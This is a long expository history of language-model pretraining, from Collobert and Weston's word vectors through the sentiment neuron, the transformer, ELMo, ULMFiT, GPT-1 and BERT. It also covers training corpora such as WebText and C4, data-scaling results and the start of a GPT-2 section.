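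Karpathy worked at OpenAI during this period and took part in Universe. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he called the focus on games "a misstep" that OpenAI had shared. He said he was suspicious of games even then, because he wanted an AI more like an accountant and couldn't see how games would lead to one. He thought his own project, an agent that operated web pages, was far too early. An agent that clicks and types at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses enormous amounts of computation and learns nothing. He said today's computer-using agents work because developers start with a language model that already has useful representations.

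This is hindsight from someone who knew which approach had won. But OpenAI reported the same difficulty with browser tasks in 2016, and copying human demonstrations solved it then. Pretraining on text supplies human examples on a far larger scale. In 2016, however, there was evidence that a network could reuse what it learned from predicting text only for narrow tasks such as classifying texts, and OpenAI's language work was just beginning.

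The work also proved useful later, so "misstep" is too harsh if it means that the work was wasted. Developers now routinely use reinforcement learning on pretrained language models. Proximal policy optimization, the algorithm that trained OpenAI Five, became a standard choice for training on human preferences. A pretrained model can solve some problems from the start, so it finds rewards that an agent acting at random would almost never reach.

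Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, still thinks text prediction is the wrong foundation. In Patel's summary of his position, animals make sense of the world from experience, without labels or language, and an AI should be able to do the same. Karpathy replied that animals don't start from scratch. He said a zebra can run within minutes of birth because evolution has already supplied most of that ability, and that pretraining is a crude but practical substitute for evolution. Patel objected that evolution passes on a way of learning, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy partly agreed. He said pretraining provides both, but too much memorized knowledge may be holding the models back.

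LeCun also still rejects text as the main basis for general AI. He left Meta, Facebook's parent company, in late 2025 to start a company that builds models of the physical world. So far, the systems with the widest range of abilities have started from pretrained language models, which supports Karpathy's view that these models had to come first. But with a better algorithm than those of 2016, an agent might still be able to learn as much from video or its own experience.

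## Language models as a source of reusable knowledge, 2015 to 2018

Game-playing agents usually learned each new task from scratch. A network trained to predict text might instead reuse what it had learned about words and sentences to classify reviews or answer questions. To test this, researchers had to apply a trained language model to another task and compare its performance with that of a network that started from random weights.

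### Word vectors from Wikipedia

In *A Unified Architecture for Natural Language Processing*, Collobert and Weston (2008) trained neural networks for several language tasks and had the networks share one table of word vectors. They were most interested in semantic role labeling, the task of working out who did what to whom. In "John ate the apple", John is the eater and the apple is the thing eaten. Most systems for this task relied on features that experts had designed by hand.

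One of the tasks needed no labels. The network took 11 consecutive words from Wikipedia and learned to score them higher than the same words with the middle one replaced at random. Collobert and Weston called this a language model, though it used the words on both sides of the middle word and did not produce probabilities. After the network was trained on 631 million words, the vectors nearest to that of "France" were those for Spain, Italy and Russia, and the nearest to that of "Xbox" were those for PlayStation and Dreamcast.

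Starting from these vectors cut the role-labeling error rate from 16.54% to 14.42%, and the best version reached 14.30%. Sharing vectors with a task based on labeled pairs of related words lowered the rate only to 15.17%. Unlabeled text helped more than any labeled task tested. But only the word vectors carried over, so the network still had to learn from labeled examples how words combine.

In an interview with Facebook (2018), after the paper won an award for lasting influence, Collobert and Weston recalled a cool reception, including arguments with several language researchers after a talk on an earlier version in 2007. They admitted that they had chosen one metric badly, but thought the main reason was that their approach threatened years of work on hand-designed features. A fuller paper took two years to get published. They gave this account a decade later, as award winners, but the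 2007 paper's low citation count, 68 in ten years, supports it.

### Pretraining the whole network

Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, reused much more than the word vectors. They pretrained an LSTM on unlabeled text and then continued training all of its weights on labeled documents, which is now called fine-tuning. They compared next-word prediction with a sequence autoencoder, a network that reads a whole document and then has to reproduce it. The table shows error rates in classifying film reviews from two websites and messages from online newsgroups:

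| Starting point for the LSTM | IMDb reviews | Newsgroups | Rotten Tomatoes reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 13.50% | 18.0% | 20.3% |
| Next-word prediction | 7.64% | 15.3% | 21.7% |
| Sequence autoencoder | 7.24% | 15.6% | 20.3% |

Both kinds of pretraining helped a great deal with long documents, but neither helped with the single-sentence Rotten Tomatoes reviews. When Dai and Le pretrained the autoencoder on 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, its error rate on Rotten Tomatoes fell to 16.7%.

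Dai and Le suspected that next-word prediction was too short-term an objective and might teach the network only what it needed for the next few words. The evidence for this was thin, since the autoencoder did better than next-word prediction on IMDb but slightly worse on the newsgroups. The size of its IMDb lead is also uncertain, because the error rate for next-word prediction is 7.64% in the paper's table but 8.98% in its text.

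*Unsupervised Pretraining for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2016) applied the idea to networks that turn one sequence into another, as in translation. It used one language model to initialize the part that processes the input and another to initialize the part that generates the output.

### The sentiment neuron

Alec Radford joined OpenAI in 2016 from Indico, a Boston startup he had helped found as a student. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever wrote that it was not obvious whether a network could learn a high-level concept just by predicting characters. They thought earlier attempts to learn general-purpose sentence vectors had done poorly partly because the networks were too small, and partly because they were trained on novels but tested on text such as product reviews.

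They therefore chose training text that resembled the test. They trained an LSTM with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes, to predict the next byte (usually one character). One pass through the reviews took a month on four graphics processors. The network reached 1.12 bits per byte.

To classify new reviews, Radford and colleagues ran the network over each one and recorded the final values of its 4,096 units. They then fitted a linear classifier to these values using labeled examples, without changing the network. The classifier was right 91.8% of the time on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. The previous best, a combination of 30 models, had scored 90.2%.

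It also needed few labels. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), it needed 232 labeled sentences to match the previous best system and 11 to match an older neural network. Both of those systems had used 6,920. OpenAI reported using 30 to 100 times fewer labels overall.

The classifier used surprisingly few of the units, and one of them tracked sentiment almost by itself. On IMDb reviews, its value fell into two clear groups, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold between the groups classified 92.30% of reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units together. When the researchers held the unit at a positive value, the network generated positive reviews, and when they held it at a negative value, the network generated mostly negative ones.

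The network probably learned to track sentiment because it helps with prediction. After "I was very", the next word is more likely to be "pleased" in a favorable review and "disappointed" in an unfavorable one, so a network that tracks the reviewer's opinion can predict many such words better. Radford and colleagues compared the unit to the cell that tracked quotation marks in Karpathy's networks. They couldn't explain why one unit held nearly all of the information about sentiment.

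They concluded that ordinary language modeling, with no changes to its objective, was enough to learn high-quality representations. The announcement went further, describing the effect as probably a general property of certain large networks that learn to predict the next step of their input. It suggested training such networks on large amounts of data to build systems that need few labels.

The experiment was much narrower than this conclusion. On Yelp reviews of businesses, accuracy rose by little more than one percentage point as the number of labeled examples grew ten-thousandfold. It ended at 95.22%, below the 95.64% of a linear classifier that counted n-grams. When the network judged how similar two image captions were in meaning, its scores had a correlation of 0.79 with human ratings, compared with 0.86 for earlier sentence vectors. Radford and colleagues blamed the training text,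 because product reviews contain little about hospitality or about caption subjects such as sea turtles. They proposed larger models and a wider mix of text as the next steps. The result showed that predicting text can teach a network a concept nobody labeled, but sentiment was unusually useful for predicting product reviews.

### The transformer

An LSTM reads text in order, so it can't process the thousandth character until it has processed the first 999. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed this restriction with the transformer, a network for machine translation. The transformer relates words to one another through attention, a weighted average whose weights the network computes separately for each text.

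Each word starts as a vector, to which the network adds a second vector for the word's position, because attention by itself ignores word order. From the result, the network computes three new vectors using learned weights. The query $q$ represents what to look for in other words, the key $k$ is what queries are compared with, and the value $v$ is the information to pass on. The output for word $i$ is

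$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\frac{e^{\,q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{\,q_i\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}$$

Here $q_i\cdot k_j$ is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps the scores from growing so large that training stalls.

Suppose a network has read "the dog slept because it" and is processing "it". The vectors have length 4, so it divides each score by 2. In this invented example, the first number in each value stands for "animal" and the second for "action":

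| Word | Query of "it" times key | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 0.56 | (1, 0) |
| slept | 2 | 1 | 0.21 | (0, 1) |
| because | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |
| it | 0 | 0 | 0.08 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.56, 0.21), so the vector for "it" now contains information about an animal and, to a lesser extent, about an action. This helps the model predict a continuation such as "was tired". In a real network, the individual numbers rarely have such clear meanings.

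The original transformer runs eight of these attention calculations in parallel in each layer, so that one can link a pronoun to its noun while another links a verb to its object. A small network then processes each position separately, and the next layer repeats the procedure. For next-word prediction, the transformer gives all later words a weight of zero, so it can learn to predict every word of a passage in a single pass, using only the words before it.

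A transformer can learn from more text than an LSTM in the same time, mainly because each of its layers handles all the positions in a passage at once. An LSTM layer has to take 512 steps, one after another, to process a passage of 512 tokens. Graphics processors are fast only when they have many calculations to do simultaneously. The sentiment network processed 12,500 characters per second on four processors. The smaller translation transformer processed about 125,000 tokens per second on eight, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison.

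Distant words are also easier to connect, because attention links them directly and the error signal doesn't have to pass back through every word in between. But the number of comparisons grows with the square of the passage's length, so doubling the length quadruples them. The model also has to generate new words one at a time, as an LSTM does.

On English-to-German translation, the smaller transformer scored 27.3 BLEU and used about a seventh of the training computation of Google's earlier recurrent system, which scored 24.6. The larger transformer scored 28.4, more than two points above the previous record.

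### ELMo, ULMFiT and GPT-1

In the first half of 2018, three groups showed that pretrained language models could improve many kinds of language systems. *Deep contextualized word representations* (Peters, Neumann and colleagues, 2018) introduced ELMo, which gives a word a different vector in each sentence, so "bank" gets one vector beside "river" and another beside "loan". ELMo consists of two LSTM language models trained on the billion-word benchmark, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. For each task, researchers usually kept these models' weights fixed and fed a mixture of their layers' outputs into a network designed for that task.

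ELMo set records on all six tasks that Peters and colleagues tried. On SQuAD, where a system must find the words in a Wikipedia passage that answer a question, it raised the F1 score from 81.1 to 85.8. F1 measures the overlap with answers that people chose. ELMo's two language models had an average perplexity of 39.7, well behind the 2016 record of 30.0. This was because Peters and colleagues had halved the size of the record network's layers to save computation. A model could thus be very useful for other tasks without being the best at prediction.

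Unlike ELMo, ULMFiT used the same network for every task. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*, Howard and Ruder (2018) pretrained an LSTM on 103 million words of Wikipedia, continued its next-word training on text from the target task, and then trained it to classify that text. Earlier attempts at fine-tuning had often erased what the network had learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. To avoid this, Howard and Ruder trained only the last layer at first, began training the others one by one, and changed the early layers more slowly than the later ones.

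ULMFiT made 18% to 24% fewer errors than the best earlier methods on three of six datasets and 2% to 8% fewer on the other three. With 100 labeled film reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on ten times as many. When it was also trained on 50,000 unlabeled reviews, it matched a network trained from scratch on a hundred times as many labeled reviews.

OpenAI combined fine-tuning with the transformer in June 2018. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues described the model, now known as GPT-1, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It had 12 layers and learned to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books. The books contained about as much text as the billion-word benchmark but kept their sentences in the original order, so the model could learn connections across paragraphs.

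The researchers adapted GPT-1 to each task by rewriting the input as a single sequence and adding one small output layer. To test whether one sentence follows from another, for example, they joined the two with a separator and trained the network to output "follows", "contradicts" or "neither". GPT-1 set records on 9 of 12 tasks and scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, where the previous best was 68.9. Its largest gain was in judging whether single sentences were grammatical, where it raised the record from 35.0 to 45.4 on a scale where 100 is perfect. It also did much better on some tasks with longer texts, such as choosing the right ending for a short story, where it raised the record from 77.6% to 86.5%.

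Across eight tasks, the full model averaged 74.7, the same transformer without pretraining averaged 59.9, and a pretrained LSTM averaged 69.1. Pretraining therefore mattered more than the choice of network. The LSTM had only one layer, so the 5.6-point gap between the two pretrained models may overstate the transformer's advantage.

The researchers also tested GPT-1 without any fine-tuning. To classify a film review, they added the word "very" at the end and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" a higher probability as the next word. For multiple-choice questions, they picked the answer with the highest average log probability per token. Performance rose steadily during pretraining, which fit their hypothesis that the model learns to do many tasks because doing them helps it predict text. These results were also the most direct evidence so far for language modeling as a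 route to general AI, but the paper was about fine-tuning and discussed them only briefly.

### BERT and filling in blanks

Four months later, Google's BERT beat GPT-1 by a wide margin with a different training objective. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that reading only from left to right wastes information. In "the bank was muddy after the flood", a left-to-right model computes its vector for "bank" without using "muddy". BERT is a transformer in which the vector for each word can draw on the words on both sides.

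Such a network can't learn by ordinary next-word prediction, because it has access to the word it must predict. Devlin and colleagues instead chose 15% of the tokens at random and trained BERT to recover them. They replaced most of the chosen tokens with a blank, but swapped 10% of them for random tokens and left another 10% unchanged. They did this because blanks don't occur in the texts of later tasks. They also trained BERT to predict whether two passages were consecutive. *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) notes that later researchers dropped this objective because it made little difference.

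| Model | Trained to predict | Training text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | next and previous words | 0.8 billion words, sentences shuffled | SQuAD: 81.1 to 85.8 |
| ULMFiT | next word | 0.1 billion words of Wikipedia | IMDb errors: 5.9% to 4.6% |
| GPT-1 | next token | 0.8 billion words of books | GLUE: 68.9 to 72.8 |
| BERT | missing tokens | 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia | GLUE: 72.8 to 80.5 |

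The larger BERT had 340 million parameters and was trained on much more text than GPT-1, so its GLUE score alone doesn't show that filling in blanks is better. But Devlin and colleagues also trained two smaller networks on the same data, one to fill in blanks and one to predict the next token. The network that filled in blanks scored higher on all five tasks they compared. The difference was only half a point on sentiment, but 9 points on recognizing paraphrases and 10 on SQuAD (87.9 against 77.8). Adding a new LSTM that read in both directions raised the left-to-right network's SQuAD score to 84.9, still 3 points lower.

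In 2018 there was good reason to prefer BERT's method, because most benchmarks asked a system to label a text or mark part of it, and the whole text was available from the start. Next-token prediction had one advantage in training, since it learns from every token instead of 15% of them, but BERT's accuracy overtook that of the left-to-right network almost immediately.

The SQuAD result also depended on the answer format. The networks had to mark the answer's first and last words in the passage, and the left-to-right network had to score each word without seeing the words after it. If it had written the answer after reading the passage and the question, it could have used all of the text.

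A model trained to predict the next word can write a translation, a summary or a program one token at a time, from left to right. BERT's training did not make this possible, because BERT learned to fill scattered gaps using the text on both sides, and a model writing new text has only the text on the left. BERT also needed a separately fine-tuned copy for each task, with labeled examples and a fixed set of possible outputs. A model that continues text can in principle take the description of a new task as part of its input, an approach OpenAI explored with GPT-2 in 2019.

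BERT also provided evidence that models that predict text better do better on other tasks. As Devlin and colleagues increased its size from 3 layers to 24, its perplexity on the missing tokens fell from 5.84 to 3.23, and its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another rose from 77.9% to 86.6%. Larger models did better even on the paraphrase task, which had only 3,600 labeled examples. The benefit of lower perplexity was much clearer here than speech engineers had usually found.

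### What the early believers expected

Howard and Ruder gave the most explicit reasons for pretraining on language modeling, which they called the ideal source task. They compared it to ImageNet, the collection of labeled photographs on which computer vision researchers had long pretrained their networks. They argued that predicting text requires some grasp of grammar, sentiment and the connections between distant words, and that text is available in nearly unlimited amounts for most subjects and languages. Translation data, which other researchers had used for pretraining, is much scarcer. Howard and Ruder blamed earlier failures on poor fine-tuning methods rather than on the approach itself.

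Howard and Ruder published these reasons alongside successful results, so the reasons don't show what they believed beforehand. But they also predicted that better language models and more varied training text would improve performance on other tasks, and GPT-1 and BERT confirmed this within the year. Radford and Sutskever had called for larger models and broader text in 2017, before GPT-1, and Sutskever had suggested in 2011 that much larger networks might predict text far better.

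Other researchers contributed methods, which are weaker evidence of what they expected. Noam Shazeer proposed the transformer's form of attention and coauthored the paper that introduced the version GPT-1 used, which has only the decoder, the part that generates text. GPT-1's method of turning structured inputs into one sequence came from a 2015 paper by Phil Blunsom and others.

Later accounts suggest the path was less planned. Pressman (2023), in *How a couple of Olin College students helped spark the AI chatbot*, quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, recalling that the company liked Radford and supported "him to do whatever he wanted". *The Research Path to GPT-4, Part 1*, a blog post that traces Radford's papers, concludes that next-token prediction began as a way to learn representations and that its wider uses emerged gradually and somewhat by accident.

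The stated goal of the 2017 and 2018 papers was to reduce the need for labeled data and task-specific design. Nearly all of their results came from training a classifier or fine-tuning a network for one task at a time. None of the papers proposed that a language model could become a general system just by continuing text.

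## Text collections large enough to train on, 1992 to 2020

In 1992, a large corpus for speech recognition held tens of millions of words. In 2018, GPT-1 was trained on roughly one billion words and BERT on roughly three billion. By 2020, OpenAI had assembled about 500 billion tokens for GPT-3. The newer collections also had longer continuous passages and covered more subjects, which may have mattered as much as their size.

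The word counts for WebText and C4 in the table are estimates based on 5.8 bytes per word, the average in the web corpus of Buck and colleagues.

| Corpus | Year | Size | Source | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 1992 | 47 million words | Articles from 1987 to 1989 | Whole articles |
| Penn Treebank | 1993 | 4.5 million words (0.9 million in the usual language-modeling version) | American English, including news | Sentences in order |
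| One Billion Word | 2013 | 0.8 billion words | Mostly news | Shuffled sentences |
| BookCorpus | 2015 | 1 billion words, with duplicates | Free self-published ebooks | Whole books |
| WikiText-103 | 2016 | 0.1 billion words | Wikipedia | Whole articles |
| WebText | 2019 | 40 GB, about 7 billion words | Pages linked from Reddit | Whole pages |
| C4 | 2019 | 750 GB, about 130 billion words | One month of Common Crawl | Pages with some lines removed |
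| GPT-3 mixture | 2020 | 499 billion tokens | Filtered Common Crawl, an expanded WebText, books, Wikipedia | Mostly whole documents |

### Newspapers, books and shuffled sentences

The builders of the *Wall Street Journal* corpus expected it to be too small. In *The Design for the Wall Street Journal-based CSR Corpus*, Paul and Baker (1992) pointed out that most speech recognition experiments still improved markedly with more training data.

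The Penn Treebank was smaller because people had to check the grammatical labels on its words. Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, who built it, found that trained annotators took about 20 minutes to correct a computer's part-of-speech labels for 1,000 words. At that rate, 4.5 million words take 1,500 hours. Language models don't need the labels, but researchers adopted part of the Treebank as a standard test for them. *Pointer Sentinel Mixture Models* (2016) criticizes the usual version for having no capital letters or punctuation and for replacing every word outside the 10,000 most common with a single "unknown" symbol. This replacement left few names of people in the text.

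The One Billion Word corpus had a different flaw, in that its sentences were in random order. The source files were already shuffled, so Chelba and colleagues could not have kept the articles whole.

Shuffling the sentences in a corpus removes the evidence a model needs to learn how they connect. Suppose "he" and "she" are equally common at the start of a sentence, and in ordinary text the name in the previous sentence nearly always determines which one appears. A model that gives the matching pronoun a probability of 95% has a loss of about 0.07 bits when that pronoun appears. After shuffling, the previous sentence comes from an unrelated article, so its name matches the pronoun only half the time. The same prediction then has a loss of 0.07 bits in half the cases and 4.3 bits in the other half, an average of 2.2 bits. A model that ignores the previous sentence has a loss of only 1 bit.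 A model trained on shuffled text therefore learns to ignore earlier sentences, and adding more shuffled text doesn't help.

Text whose sentences have been shuffled can still teach a model grammar and word meanings within each sentence, which is why ELMo was so useful despite training on the One Billion Word corpus. But when OpenAI tested GPT-2 on eight standard language-modeling datasets, One Billion Word was the only one on which it failed to set a record. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to the corpus's size and shuffling.

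WikiText-103 kept its text continuous by using whole Wikipedia articles that the site's editors had rated "Good" or "Featured". BookCorpus used whole books, and Radford and colleagues chose it for GPT-1 because its text was continuous.

BookCorpus was a strange sample of English. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT had collected it to match film dialogue with passages in books. *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (Bandy and Vincent, 2021) reports that its 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books. About a quarter of the files were romances, and 98 were empty.

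### Common Crawl

Common Crawl is a public archive of the web run by a nonprofit of the same name. Its programs visit web pages and save them, and anyone can download the pages as the original HTML or as plain text. The crawls from 2012 and 2013 that Buck and colleagues used covered about 8 billion pages, and two thirds of the text was English. By 2019, a single month's crawl produced around 20 terabytes of text.

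*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model and the C4 corpus, describes most of that text as gibberish or boilerplate, such as menus, error messages and duplicates. Much of a model's training on it would go toward predicting phrases like "Log in" and "Privacy Policy". OpenAI had the same problem in early experiments, and the two companies solved it differently.

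### WebText's filter

OpenAI relied on people's choices. It built WebText in four steps:

1. It collected links that users of the discussion site Reddit had posted to other websites by the end of 2017, and kept those with at least 3 karma, a score based on other users' votes. WebText started from 45 million such links.
2. Two programs extracted the text from each page's HTML.
3. OpenAI removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest with simple rules.
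4. It took out Wikipedia, because many tests use Wikipedia text, and pages in languages other than English.

This left slightly over 8 million documents. Three karma is a weak sign of quality, since a link can earn it by being funny, but it means a few people thought the page was worth sharing, which a crawler can't detect.

The filter's main drawback is that little text passes it. The T5 paper found that only about 2 of C4's 750 gigabytes came from pages on a list of Reddit links. Applying the same filter to a full year of crawls yielded only 17 gigabytes.

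### C4's rules

C4 stands for "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus". Google's researchers started from the crawl of April 2019 and kept pages that a language detector judged to be English with at least 99% probability. They then applied rules that needed no human judgment of individual pages. Some of the rules removed single lines, as in this invented recipe page:

| Line | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
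| Home Recipes Log in | removed | no punctuation mark at the end |
| Please turn on Javascript to see comments. | removed | contains "Javascript" |
| Whisk the eggs and sugar until pale. | kept | |
| Serves four | removed | no punctuation mark at the end |
| Enjoy! | removed | fewer than three words |

The researchers also removed whole pages that had fewer than five sentences or that contained any word from a list of obscene and offensive terms, the placeholder phrase "lorem ipsum", or a curly bracket, which is common in computer code and rare in prose. Finally, if the same three sentences in a row appeared more than once in the corpus, they kept only one copy.

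The rules removed about 88% of the English text, including some that a general system could use. They cut lines like "Serves four", and the curly bracket rule excluded most pages that teach programming in languages such as C or Java.

For GPT-3, OpenAI combined the two approaches. It started with 41 monthly crawls from Common Crawl, which held 45 terabytes of compressed text. It kept the pages most similar to collections it already considered good and removed near-duplicates, which left 570 gigabytes, or about 400 billion tokens. OpenAI then added an expanded WebText, Wikipedia and two collections of books. It sampled these sources unevenly, so training went through the expanded WebText about 2.9 times but covered less than half of the Common Crawl text.

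### Tasks in ordinary web pages

Web text also contains different kinds of writing from newspapers. People on the web answer each other's questions, summarize articles, explain foreign phrases and post code under a description of what it does. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) describes these as naturally occurring demonstrations of many tasks.

Radford, Wu and colleagues list translations they found in WebText. In one, a politician's French remark is followed by the words "which translates as" and an English version. To predict the English words well, a model has to use the French ones. Next-word prediction therefore includes translation as a special case:

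$$-\log P(\text{English version}\mid \text{earlier text, French remark, “which translates as”})$$

This loss is part of the total that training reduces, just as it would be in a dataset built for translation. Such examples are rare on the web, whereas a translation dataset consists entirely of them. In a simplified test, models could learn tasks this way but did so much more slowly than with direct training.

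OpenAI had tried to remove non-English text from WebText, and a detector found only 10 megabytes of French in its 40 gigabytes, or one part in 4,000. GPT-2 still learned to translate a little. People online often introduce summaries with "TL;DR:", short for "too long, didn't read". GPT-2's summaries scored lower when the prompt left out this cue, so the model had apparently learned the convention from web pages.

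A newspaper corpus also contains some summaries and translated quotations, but fewer kinds of task. The usual version of the Penn Treebank lacks most of the punctuation that would mark such passages.

### How much the text mattered

The T5 researchers tested the effect of the training text by changing it and keeping everything else the same. They pretrained a transformer with 220 million parameters on 34 billion tokens, drawn from a different collection each time, and then fine-tuned it on each task. SuperGLUE is a harder successor to the GLUE tests:

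| Pretraining text | Size | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 745 GB | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| The same crawl without C4's rules | 6.1 TB | 81.5 | 78.8 | 68.0 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 17 GB | 84.0 | 81.4 | 71.4 |
| Wikipedia | 16 GB | 81.9 | 81.3 | 68.0 |
| Wikipedia and BookCorpus | 20 GB | 83.7 | 82.1 | 73.2 |

Filtering helped on every task, but the model trained on unfiltered text scored only a few points lower. Raw crawl text therefore seems usable, at least for a model that will be fine-tuned, although even the unfiltered version had gone through the language detector, which rejects some gibberish. A model trained on the 17 gigabytes of pages linked from Reddit did at least as well on these tests as one trained on a collection more than 40 times larger.

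The high SuperGLUE score for Wikipedia and BookCorpus came almost entirely from one reading test that draws many of its passages from fiction. Matching the text to the task therefore helped more than adding text. This is a problem when a model is meant to handle tasks not chosen in advance, and the obvious solution is to include text of every kind.

In a second experiment, the researchers cut C4 down and repeated what was left until the model had again processed 34 billion tokens:

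| Different tokens | Passes | GLUE | SQuAD | SuperGLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of C4 | less than 1 | 83.3 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| 537 million | 64 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 72.0 |
| 134 million | 256 | 82.6 | 79.8 | 70.0 |
| 34 million | 1,024 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 64.8 |
| 8 million | 4,096 | 76.3 | 70.9 | 59.3 |

Half a billion tokens were enough for a model of this size. With far fewer, the loss on the training text fell sharply while test scores dropped, which suggests that the model was memorizing the text.

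Later work on next-token prediction found that repetition does harm sooner. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues reported in 2023 that up to four passes through the same text are nearly as good as new text, and that further passes add less and less. These results are compatible with T5's because the experiments differed. Muennighoff's group measured the loss itself and used models of up to 9 billion parameters, and larger models memorize more easily. T5 also learned by filling in randomly chosen gaps, so its training examples differed somewhat on each pass.

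### Balancing parameters and tokens

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind asked how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and more text. They trained over 400 models and described the loss with the formula

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text. The second term shrinks as the model grows and the third as the text grows. If $D$ stays fixed, the third term stays too, however large the model becomes.

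Training compute is roughly proportional to $N\times D$, the number of parameters times the number of training tokens, so doubling the model's size with the same compute means halving the text. DeepMind found that model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, with around 20 tokens per parameter. It tested this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla clearly outperformed DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which took about as much compute to train but had 280 billion parameters and only 300 billion tokens. GPT-3 had fewer than two tokens per parameter, so by this standard it was far too large for its training text.

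If training used every token once, the rule suggests a model of roughly 2 million parameters for the *Wall Street Journal* corpus, 40 to 50 million for One Billion Word or BookCorpus, and about 49 billion for the 975 billion tokens that Buck and colleagues extracted from Common Crawl. These sizes make the most efficient use of computation, but they aren't upper limits. GPT-1 had 117 million parameters and was trained for 100 passes through BookCorpus.

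### Would the corpora of 2010 have been enough?

One can assess whether general language models needed web-scale text by asking how well a transformer would have performed if trained on the text available in 2010.

The text available in 2008 would probably have been enough to show the benefits of pretraining followed by fine-tuning. Collobert and Weston had 631 million words of Wikipedia that year, more than the 537 million tokens that were enough for T5's baseline, and GPT-1's corpus was not much larger. T5 scored lower with Wikipedia alone than with a mixture of sources, so the gains might have been a few points smaller, but still large enough to notice.

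None of the T5 experiments tested whether a model could perform tasks from a prompt alone, because each model was fine-tuned before testing. If that ability depends on demonstrations that appear occasionally in varied text, models would have learned little of it from encyclopedia articles and news, and a few hundred million words of any text would have contained too few examples. Suitable text did exist by 2007, when Google's translation group had 2 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. By DeepMind's rule, that was enough for a model of about 100 billion parameters. The group lacked a network that could learn from so much text in a reasonable time, and neural models were still too slow for that in 2015.

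Large and varied corpora were therefore probably necessary for the later results, but a lack of them wasn't what held language modeling back in 2010. The standard benchmarks made the need for such corpora hard to notice, because a researcher who tried a transformer only on the Penn Treebank or on shuffled news would have seen lower perplexity and very little sign of any other improvement.

### How much text is left in 2026

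The research group Epoch AI has pushed back its forecast of when the supply of text will run out. *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022) predicted that models would exhaust high-quality language data before 2026. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human-written text, after allowing for quality and repeated use, at around 300 trillion tokens (Epoch's 90% interval is 100 to 1,000 trillion). It predicted that models would use all of that stock between 2026 and 2032.

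This tenfold uncertainty shifts the date by only about two years if training sets keep growing as fast as they did. In Semafor's *Is there enough text to feed the AI beast?* (2024), Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, said training data was growing 200% a year, or tripling, while data on the internet was growing 7%. Kimi K2 used 15.5 trillion tokens in 2025. If that amount tripled every year, it would reach 100 trillion in under two years and 1,000 trillion in under four. Growth may well slow before then, which would make the text last longer.

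Developers also train on synthetic data, meaning text that models write. Kimi K2's developers had a model rewrite factual passages in different styles. Training once on ten rewritten versions taught their model more facts than training ten times on the original. Rewriting makes better use of the information in existing text but adds none. Models can produce new training material in areas such as mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers and keep only the correct ones. This is much harder in subjects like history, where checking a claim usually means going back to what people have written.

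The law may restrict the supply of training text before the text runs out. Many of the books in BookCorpus contained notices forbidding redistribution, and Bandy and Vincent quote an author who hadn't imagined a machine could read the book. In June 2025, a US federal judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic agreed that year to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books. Website owners can also ask crawlers to stay away. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that such requests had grown within about a year to cover roughly 5% of the tokens in C4 and more than a quarter of the tokens from its most important, actively maintained sources.

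## GPT-2, scaling laws and GPT-3, 2019 to 2020

In 2018 a pretrained language model still needed labeled examples and further training for every new task. OpenAI's next two models could attempt a task from a prompt alone. GPT-2, announced in February 2019, usually performed poorly this way. OpenAI then found that a model's loss falls along a predictable curve as the model grows. The curve didn't predict what a larger model would be able to do, so training GPT-3 was still risky. GPT-3, which followed in May 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and sometimes matched systems that researchers had fine-tuned for the task.

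### Tasks written as text

A network built for one task estimates the probability of an output given an input. A general system may have to treat the same input in different ways, since an English paragraph could be something to translate, to summarize or to answer questions about. Radford and colleagues therefore argued that it should estimate

$$P(\text{output}\mid \text{input},\ \text{task})$$

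Earlier systems often had a separate component for each task, but words can also specify the task. A translation example can be written as one sequence containing the instruction "translate to French", an English text and its French version. In 2018 Bryan McCann and colleagues trained a single network on ten tasks in this form.

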